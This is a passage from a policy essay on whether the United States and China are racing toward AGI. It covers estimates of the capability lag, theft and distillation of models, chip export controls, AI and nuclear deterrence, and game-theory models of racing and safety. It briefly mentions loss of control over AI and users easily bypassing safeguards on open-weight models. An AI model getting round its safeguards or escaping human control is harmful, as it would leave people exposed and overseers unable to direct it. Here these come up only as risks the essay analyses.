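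Critics answer that treating China as a racer may turn it into one, and Triolo calls the arms race to AGI a self-fulfilling prophecy. The security dilemma would apply here too. Washington restricts chips and announces that it must dominate AI, so Beijing decides that it cannot depend on American technology and invests heavily in its own. American officials then take the new Chinese chips and models as proof of a race and tighten the controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar snowball effect already under way and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

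Chinese state media make the same case, for example in Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Beijing Review, 2026). The article isn't evidence of China's good faith, because Beijing would benefit if Americans believed this argument and relaxed their controls, but the reasoning holds regardless of who publishes it.

Talk of a race can also weaken the people in China who want to go carefully. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails.

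The prophecy of a race has so far come true for chips much more than for AGI. American controls gave Beijing a strong reason to build its own semiconductor industry, and it is doing so. But American officials have talked publicly about a race to AGI since at least November 2024, and the Five-Year Plan that China's leaders approved sixteen months later promises only to explore AGI. If race talk alone could provoke a Chinese crash programme, there should be more sign of one by now. Triolo's explanation in 2025 was that officials in Beijing knew the American theory of decisive advantage but had probably not thought through its implications.

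China's leaders might start racing if they saw the United States succeed, even though American talk has not persuaded them to. Gwern imagines the United States building AGI first while China is not racing. When the United States shows its AGI to the world, Xi realises how badly he has misjudged the situation, and China starts a national emergency programme that will catch up in a year. Gwern asks what the United States would do with that year. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy the economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once it became clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme.

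## Whether being first would give a lasting advantage

In Gwern's scenario, the United States has AGI for a year before China does. To turn that year into lasting dominance, the United States would have to limit what China could copy, use AI to improve AI faster than China could, and apply the results to weapons and industry. It would also have to make China's nuclear weapons useless, because it couldn't dictate terms to China while China could still destroy Los Angeles.

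Some people expect all this to follow quickly once a country has superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner's prediction that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as outmatched as the Aztecs were by the conquistadors. But the conquistadors also had help from thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic, and the Aztecs, unlike today's great powers, had no nuclear weapons.

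### How far ahead the United States is

Most published measurements of the lead compare closed models, which people can use only through their developers, with open-weight ones. This is a rough substitute for comparing the two countries, since the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of cyber skills alone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results on cyber skills and visual reasoning. David Sacks, quoted in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, and the opinion article in The Cipher Brief compare the two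 countries directly, but without stating a method.

| Estimate | Date (2026) | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief | April | 2–3 months | Chinese and American frontier models |
| Epoch AI | May | about 4 months | Open-weight and closed models on a general index, averaged since January |
| yaroslavvb | June | 3.4 months | GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and an earlier closed model with a matching general score |
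| Sacks, in Axios | June | 6–9 months | China and the United States overall |
| AISI | July | 4–7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models on cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI | September | about 7 months | Open-weight and closed models on reasoning about photos of furniture assembly |
| Epoch AI | October | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3 against closed models on a cyber index |

The estimates differ partly because people test different things. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the models cover. Open-weight models are about four months behind closed models on the general indexes, but closer to seven months behind on some narrower tests.

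A lag in months is also backward-looking. yaroslavvb calculates it by finding the date when a closed model first matched the open model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A government would mainly want to know how long Chinese developers will take to reach 60, which the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure.

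The measurements also leave out models that only their developers can test. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good unreleased models. American companies may too, so the true lead could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

The tests also show different trends. AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. According to Axios's summary, Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. All the 2026 estimates in the table put the gap at less than a year.

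### How a follower catches up

Catching up usually takes fewer resources than leading, because a follower knows which methods worked and can skip many of the failed experiments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner (2025), who point to diminishing returns from adding computing power and data. The leader needs more and more of both for each improvement, while the follower can also learn from the leader's models.

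Theft would be the fastest way to catch up. A model's trained parameters, or weights, are stored as a file, so a spy who copied it would have the whole model. Security is commonly rated on a five-level scale, where a company at level five could hold off a well-funded state that made the theft a top priority. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that quick fixes over a few months could get them to four or five. Miles Brundage, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, notes that hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic claimed protection against sophisticated attackers, but not those working for a state.

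Stealing a model's weights gives a rival only a copy of that model at one moment. The rival needs chips to run it and skilled people to improve it, and will fall behind again unless it can keep stealing or learn to make the next model itself.

A follower can distil a model without a break-in by collecting the answers it needs through the model's ordinary paid service. This recovers only part of the leader's ability, and it works only on models that the leader lets outsiders use. An American company could prevent Chinese firms from distilling its best model by keeping it for its own research, but it would lose the revenue from selling access. A company that expected AGI within months might accept that loss, so distillation could stop working when the lead mattered most.

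Open publication gives everyone a model close to the frontier. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) applies this to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. American officials were debating how to release it, but if a freely available model can soon do much the same, restricting Mythos would only briefly delay the spread of those skills. The Decoder adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

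But the follower still remains behind. Lambert describes open models as currently in a state of perpetual catch-up. A country that relies on copying can stay a few months behind almost indefinitely, and whether that is good enough depends on what the leader can do in those months.

### Whether export controls preserve the lead

A leader's most durable advantage is probably computing power, because a spy cannot copy a data centre. Developers need chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Only a few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs them, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that the manufacturers need. The United States can therefore limit China's supply by restricting sales from a handful of firms, as long as its allies cooperate.

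The US export rules of October 2022 required a licence to sell chips above set performance levels to China. Nvidia designed slower versions just below the limits, and Washington restricted those too in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, another chip made for China, then reversed its decision within months. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the more powerful H200 and began considering applications case by case. US policy has thus shifted from denying China advanced chips to allowing sales of some while withholding the best.

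The main evidence against the controls is that the lead shrank while they were in force. Experts once assumed the lead was more than a year, according to The Cipher Brief, which describes the controls as having "diminishing effectiveness". It says they may have slowed China's training of new frontier models but have not reduced China's advantage in putting AI to use.

A shrinking lead doesn't show that the controls failed, though, because nobody knows how fast it would have shrunk without them. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the cutting-edge chips and data it needs for a competitive frontier model. Brundage cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese companies had flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around the controls. This shows that companies can evade the controls, but also that the controls hinder them, since they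 wouldn't need to carry data abroad if good chips were easy to get at home.

The chip export controls probably do more to stop China from overtaking the United States than from following closely behind, because following takes less computing power. They would matter more if AI systems did most of the research, since a country with five times as many chips could run perhaps five times as many artificial researchers. But they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless. They therefore make the most sense to someone who expects AGI within a few years.

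### One decisive step or a gap of many

On Epoch's index, open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Few people would expect an army using GPT-5.5 to conquer one using GPT-5. Those who think a lead of a few months would be decisive must believe either that some later improvement will matter far more or that the gap will grow.

To separate these possibilities, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability rising in numbered levels. If both countries gain one level a month and the United States is four months ahead, it leads by four levels.

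If a single step is decisive, a country that reaches some level of AI capability, say 30, can dominate any country still at 29. If the United States reaches that level first, it wins. Even a one-week lead would be enough, provided the United States could act at once.

If only a large gap is decisive, a country at level 30 may dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 26. When the United States reaches level 30, China is at level 26, so the American lead is four levels, 11 short of the 15 needed. Going faster doesn't help unless it also widens the gap, so the United States could stay ahead throughout the race without ever dominating China.

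*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, assumes that the first country to build an AGI it can control dominates the other in every domain. The history of weapons mostly suggests that the advantage depends on the size of the lead. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares generations of AI to generations of fighter aircraft. A small fleet of fifth-generation jets would do well against a larger second-generation fleet, but the narrower the gap between generations, the more equal the fight.

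Being first gave limited leverage even with the atomic bomb, which a country either had or did not have. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but it could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe. It had few bombs at first and did not want another war. A country that is first to build a weapon still needs time to produce it in quantity and must be willing to use it.

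### When AI improves AI

A small lead could become a large gap if AI sped up AI research. Suppose that in the example each country's progress jumps from one level a month to five once it reaches level 10. When the United States reaches level 10, China is at level 6. Four months later, the United States is at level 30 and China is at level 10. The American lead is still four months, but it has grown from 4 levels to 20, more than the 15 needed for dominance.

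China then speeds up as well. If the United States keeps up its pace, the gap stays at 20 levels. If progress stalls at level 30 because further improvements are much harder to find, China will catch up within another four months. In that case, the United States would have led by 15 levels or more for a little over two months. The advantage lasts only if the acceleration starts while the rival is still behind and continues long enough for the leader to use what it gains.

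There is some evidence that the acceleration has begun. Amodei, as mentioned earlier, claims that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible in the crucial role coding agents now play in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the possible effects of advanced AI, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if scaling continues.

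The survey's respondents were guessing about a situation nobody has experienced. Amodei knows much more about what happens inside a leading company, but he benefits if people believe him. An AI that writes most of a company's code may not speed up its research much, because researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish.

Laboratories have also dropped plans for automated research. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level AI researcher to work on alignment, but disbanded the team behind the project in 2024. Companies drop projects for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about what AI can do, but it is a reason not to treat announced plans as forecasts.

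Sceptics expect diminishing returns to slow AI's improvement of itself. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, better artificial researchers may only keep progress at its old speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that diminishing returns from chips and data need not apply to algorithms. An AI that found a more efficient way to train models could produce a better AI on the same chips, and that AI might then find a further improvement. Such a loop could run in months, while one that depended on better hardware would have to wait for new factories. Nobody knows how soon the returns from better algorithms would diminish too.

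Estimates of the lead in months cannot show whether being first would give a lasting advantage, because the lag can stay the same while the gap in ability grows, as it does in the example. Differences in what the models can do would be a better warning sign.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even an intelligence explosion might not give any country a decisive advantage, because it raises the risk of losing control of the AI, and a government can't gain an advantage from AI it can't direct.

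### From better AI to weapons and factories

In the same collection as Brundage's chapter, the political scientist James Fearon considers what would happen if AGI produced a brilliant idea for coordinating drone swarms. Besides the factories and trained units that Bauschard mentions, the country would need people to settle disputes between parts of the armed forces and make thousands of small decisions about production and use. This work involves conflicting interests and information scattered among thousands of people, so more intelligence wouldn't remove every delay. Fearon thinks the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, which he believes depends as much on government as on technology.

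Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more optimistic about speed. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, even without better robots, because so much of the cost is engineering and paperwork. He cites the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. He also cites star trackers, which tell a satellite which way it is pointing and can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

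Pimpale's figures support a large saving, but not obviously a tenfold one. If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies would still have 31–51% of their costs, so their spending would fall by about 50–70%. To cut it by 90%, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of making the rockets. Some of that cost is office work and overpriced components, as he says, but some is welding, metal and fuel.

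How long a lead lasts matters as much as cost. In the example where progress stalled, the United States had a decisive gap for little more than two months, which is too short to build much. A lead that brief is useful mainly for things software can do at once, such as hacking, analysing intelligence and planning. Building Aschenbrenner's interceptors would require a lead that lasted through years of construction, or robots that could cut that time to months.

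A country could still gain something important without dominating its rival. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russia's advance. If China were first to have AI that could find and hit American ships and bases much more accurately, it might use that AI in an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that once both sides had AGI, it would favour the defender, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground.

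### AI against the nuclear deterrent

Fearon argues that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer or dictate to a nuclear-armed one. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, he says, war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

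AI would change this only if it took away the weaker side's ability to strike back. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, said on a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that there are three ways to do this. An attacker could destroy all the weaker side's weapons before launch, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

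*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the attacker's gain if it does, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the attacker's loss from the attempt itself, whatever the outcome. The attacker breaks even when V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the break-even gain is about 122 with a 90% chance of success, but only about 20 with a 99% chance. AI could therefore weaken deterrence by making a first strike more likely to succeed, even if success remained uncertain.

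But 99% is very hard to reach. If a country has 100 hidden weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker's chance of destroying them all is only about 37%. To reach 99% overall, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each weapon. These figures assume that the chances are independent. They might not be, since a breakthrough that exposed one submarine might expose the rest, while the attacker might fall for the same decoy every time.

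Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Pimpale thinks large groups of radar satellites could spot the faint wakes that moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface, and that laser satellites could detect even stationary ones down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. Sanchez (2026) disagrees in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. He finds that AI can improve detection only by analysing the sounds underwater microphones pick up, that the improvement is gradual, and that a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely.

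Winter-Levy explains why submarines are so hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are growing noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Drones can operate only for a limited time, and the defender can jam their signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. One missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Sanchez and Winter-Levy make the stronger case about known methods. Neither can rule out a method that only a superintelligence would think of. But such a method would still need hardware, and the satellites and drones would be visible long before they covered the oceans.

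Missile defence could intercept the missiles that survived a first strike, so even an imperfect system could be dangerous. Its weakness has always been cost. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. He supposes that AI could cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold saving, but he predicts a tenfold one, which would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment.

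Fearon expects the other side to respond. It could add decoys, or missiles that change course at random, which no intelligence could predict. If missiles stopped working, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences by travelling underwater. A country that feared for its submarines in the open ocean could put them in a large lake, out of reach of enemy vessels.

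Cyberattacks might delay a launch, but governments can disconnect the most important systems from outside networks, and they would eventually repair the damage. An attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the repairs were finished. The weapons don't depend on advanced computing. The first nuclear bombs contained no computing equipment, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute.

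The most serious doubt about countermeasures, raised in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), is that they may come too late. According to the paper, the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If a rival's AI produced new ways to defeat these forces every year, the United States could not rebuild them fast enough. Pimpale adds that the weaker side might run out of money, since each new silo could cost more than the weapons needed to destroy it.

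But the attacker also has to build things, and its task is harder because it must defeat every weapon, while the defender needs only a few to survive. Decoys and hidden bombs are also much quicker to produce than submarines. So nuclear deterrence would probably survive a lead of several months, and perhaps of several years. It would be in real danger if one country had both a very long lead in AI and factories that could build new weapons in months. Some of the countermeasures that preserved deterrence would also be dangerous. A world with nuclear bombs hidden in foreign cities would be less safe than today's, even if no country dominated it.

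The attacker's leaders would also have to trust a plan that nobody could test. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. It never tried to use that advantage to disarm the Soviet Union. Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asks whether the president would believe them.

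## Whether incentives force states to race

A president who doubted that AI could ever find all of China's missiles might still want the most powerful AI as fast as possible, because China might build it if America didn't. Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to arms control in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as calling an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful". He argued that any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. If he is right, leaders have to race whether or not they want to.

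Whether he is right depends on what each country stands to gain or lose. Researchers have tried to work this out with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both stayed silent than if they betrayed each other.

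Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this game to express the case for racing before they criticise it. Each country either races or holds back, and a higher score means a better outcome for that country. With the United States and China as the players, the scores are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
| The United States races | United States 4, China 0 | 2 each |

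If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust doesn't help, since even a government certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing.

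Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the scores matters, not their exact size. They change the scores as their argument proceeds:

| What they take into account | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Being first may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
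| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the risk of catastrophe makes a race worse for both countries, but each still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gives a country a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races.

Once the score for racing alone falls to 3, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing "is no longer the dominant strategy". This is true only if a dominant strategy must be strictly better whatever the rival does. A government certain that its rival will hold back gets 3 either way, but if there is any chance that the rival will race, racing is better. If Washington puts that chance at 10%, for example, racing scores 2.8 on average and holding back scores 2.7. This change would therefore not persuade a nervous government to hold back.

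The result changes if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. Suppose racing alone scores 2, because even a country with no competitor might lose control of its AI or suffer a coup. Let p be the probability that China races. The United States then scores 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p, by racing, and 3(1 − p) by holding back. Racing scores higher only if p is above one half, so a government that put the chance at 30% would hold back.

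The final version of the scores works the same way, except that racing is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if he trusts the other to do his part. Katzke and Futerman also think superintelligence presents this kind of trust dilemma. Good evidence that the rival is holding back can stop a race in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

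But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they expect cooperation and deterrence to reduce the risks, which is partly what sceptics doubt. Aschenbrenner argues that rivals could not make such arrangements work. If the score stayed at 3, their argument would hold only if a country racing alone did worse than one that shares in restraint. This is plausible if the technology is dangerous in itself, but less plausible if most of the danger comes from haste, because a country with nobody close behind it can slow down.

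Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that the tables leave out another of their arguments. The tables treat each country's choice as independent, but a country that races may convince its rival that it has to race too. Racing is still dominant with the scores in the second row. But if American racing raised the chance of Chinese racing from 30% to 70%, the United States would score 1.9 by racing and 2.1 by holding back.

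Racing can be a mistake even when it is the best response to whatever the rival does, because it can push the rival to race too. How much this matters depends on how strongly the rival reacts. American talk about AGI has not yet led China to start a crash programme, but a real American breakthrough might provoke a much stronger reaction.

### How dangerous AI has to be

Hunter Ash, whom the LessWrong post also quotes, thinks restraint makes sense and deterrence works only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". He points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same action. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built AGI.

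The philosophy teacher who wrote the post replies that the necessary risk depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. In the model, nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence. If one side builds it alone, that side either wins or loses control, and loss of control is a catastrophe for both. If both sides build it, each has an even chance of finishing first.

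Let G be the gain from winning, H the harm from a catastrophe, and q the chance that the first country to build superintelligence loses control of it. A country racing alone expects (1 − q)G − qH. Mutual restraint, which yields zero, is better for it if q is above G / (G + H). That threshold is 10% if the harm is nine times the gain, and 1% if it is 99 times the gain. Ash's figure of 50% is right only for someone who considers the harm and the gain equal.

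The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. The author concludes that an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible in principle above the threshold, and that company heads who put the risk at 10% or more, such as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, ought to accept it.

The conclusion is correct within the model, but an agreement would be very fragile if the risk were just above the threshold. If the harm is nine times the gain and the risk is 11%, a country does better by racing once it thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that its rival will race. With a risk of 20%, that chance would have to exceed about 56%. Two governments that both considered AI dangerous enough to justify stopping might therefore still race because neither fully trusted the other.

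The threshold also depends on whose gain counts. One commenter pointed out that winning could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might value winning about as much as he feared catastrophe, which would bring the threshold back to 50%. The author also concedes that if the benefit of winning outweighs the harm of losing, and the risk is very low, both sides may prefer a race to mutual restraint, in which case there is no dilemma.

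In their RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar dividing line. They assume that one of two countries is certain to build AGI first and that both governments judge the risks and benefits alike. The country that comes first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x.

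Accelerating therefore adds 0.5 − x to a country's chance of coming first, whatever its rival does. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If the product is smaller than c, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.2. Accelerating is then worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. If it costs 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it costs 20, they can both hold back. But if the country that comes second can copy the winner cheaply, coming second might be worth 80. Accelerating would then be worth only 4, so even at a cost of 10 both countries could hold back and neither would gain by accelerating alone. The evidence that followers catch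 up within months therefore suggests that states have less reason to race than officials often suppose.

In the model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is already accelerating adds none by joining in. This assumption favours racing more than it may appear to, and Abraham and colleagues list it among those that future work could change.

Changing it can reverse the result. Suppose the cost is 20 if one country accelerates and 40 if both do. Joining a race then adds 20 to the cost and brings a benefit of only 16, so a country should hold back even if it is sure that its rival won't. Doubling the cost would be reasonable if each reckless project might cause its own catastrophe, but not if the first project to finish determined the outcome, as the LessWrong post assumes.

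Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Until it does, countries earn ordinary returns from their AI. In the simplest version, each country picks one pace and keeps to it. With the numbers above and a cost of 10, the temptation to accelerate is worth 16 − 10, or 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns at least about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

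It is doubtful that careful development earns more than fast development, since a company that moves faster usually has better products to sell. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. That threat works if each country can detect the other's cheating, AGI is far enough away, and both earn more when both are careful than when both rush. The last condition is more plausible than the claim that careful development earns more than fast development, because two countries rushing at once spend enormous sums to stay level.

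Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in a more recent RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's model, the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but the dominant outcome of a single round is mutual sabotage. The chance of revolutionary weapons, the possibility of striking first and repeated play all make cooperation harder. Since repeated play helps cooperation in the earlier RAND model but hurts it in this one, long experience of each other may not calm two rivals. Root also finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible if they accumulate.

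Across these models, two countries can escape the prisoner's dilemma if they fear a catastrophe enough and expect little enough from coming first. But leaders act on what they believe, and those in Washington and Beijing may believe different things. One leader who sees no danger may be enough to start a race. Suppose the American president considers the warnings about AI a hoax, while his Chinese counterpart takes them seriously. The president sees no danger in racing, so he races. His counterpart would have held back if the United States had, but now races too, because in a stag hunt the best response to a rival who races is usually to race.

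### How much safety a leader gives up

The analysis so far has covered only whether each country chooses to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how careful the competitors will be once a race is under way. It is probably the best-known formal model of an AI race.

Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. A team that succeeds gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

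Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which differ by D (Δ in Armstrong and colleagues' notation). If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The follower would then win, with a probability of success of about s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D / e.

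The leader can therefore be as careful as D / e without tempting the follower to overtake. If D is smaller than e, the probability of disaster is 1 − D / e. If D is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe.

Suppose enmity is 0.5. With a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a gap of 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 20%. This supports the claim by Amodei and others that a larger lead improves safety.

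But enmity matters as much as the lead. If enmity rises to 1, a lead of 0.4 leaves a 60% chance of disaster instead of 20%. A government that convinces itself that a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction needs a far larger lead before it can justify being careful. The leader wins in every case, so the follower's threat to cut corners changes only how dangerous the winning AI is.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Skill matters little when capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, and much more when they range from 0 to 2. When enmity is 0.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

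| Teams | Range of capability | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 5 | 0 to 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. If two teams learn that they are equally strong, each will see that it could win by taking slightly fewer precautions, and they will keep undercutting each other until neither takes any. Teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to think that a small cut in safety would decide the race. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's strength or only their own varies. Knowing everyone's can be safer when skill counts for little and enmity is low.

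More teams usually make a race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) take a more favourable view of information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that information can raise or lower the risk, because rivals may cut corners if they learn that they are close and relax if they learn that they are far apart. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assume an extreme case, in which the highest score always wins, and this may partly explain why information looks so harmful in their model.

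Estimates of the American lead run from three months to eighteen. Proof that it was eighteen might calm Washington, but proof that it was only three might alarm it. Kreps, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, hopes that faster progress towards AGI will make the strategic balance clearer and therefore more stable. The formal models suggest that clarity helps only if it shows that one side is comfortably ahead.

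Nobody can measure a capability gap of 0.1 or an enmity of 0.5, so the 80% figure is not a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team races. As Abraham and colleagues point out, the model leaves out the incentives that lead countries to invest at all. It describes the danger of a race already under way, and it fits companies, which decide how much to test before each release, better than it fits governments.

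### What companies have done

Several heads of AI companies talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, then went on building more powerful AI. Hassabis has said that society may not be ready for AGI. Yet Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, which owns Hassabis's laboratory, pushed Google's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks. According to Abraham and colleagues, he described this as necessary to win the race to AGI.

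Others seem less reluctant. Rendall and colleagues quote an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg stresses "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that moves fast simply because it expects to profit isn't being forced to race, and better assurances about its competitors would not slow it down.

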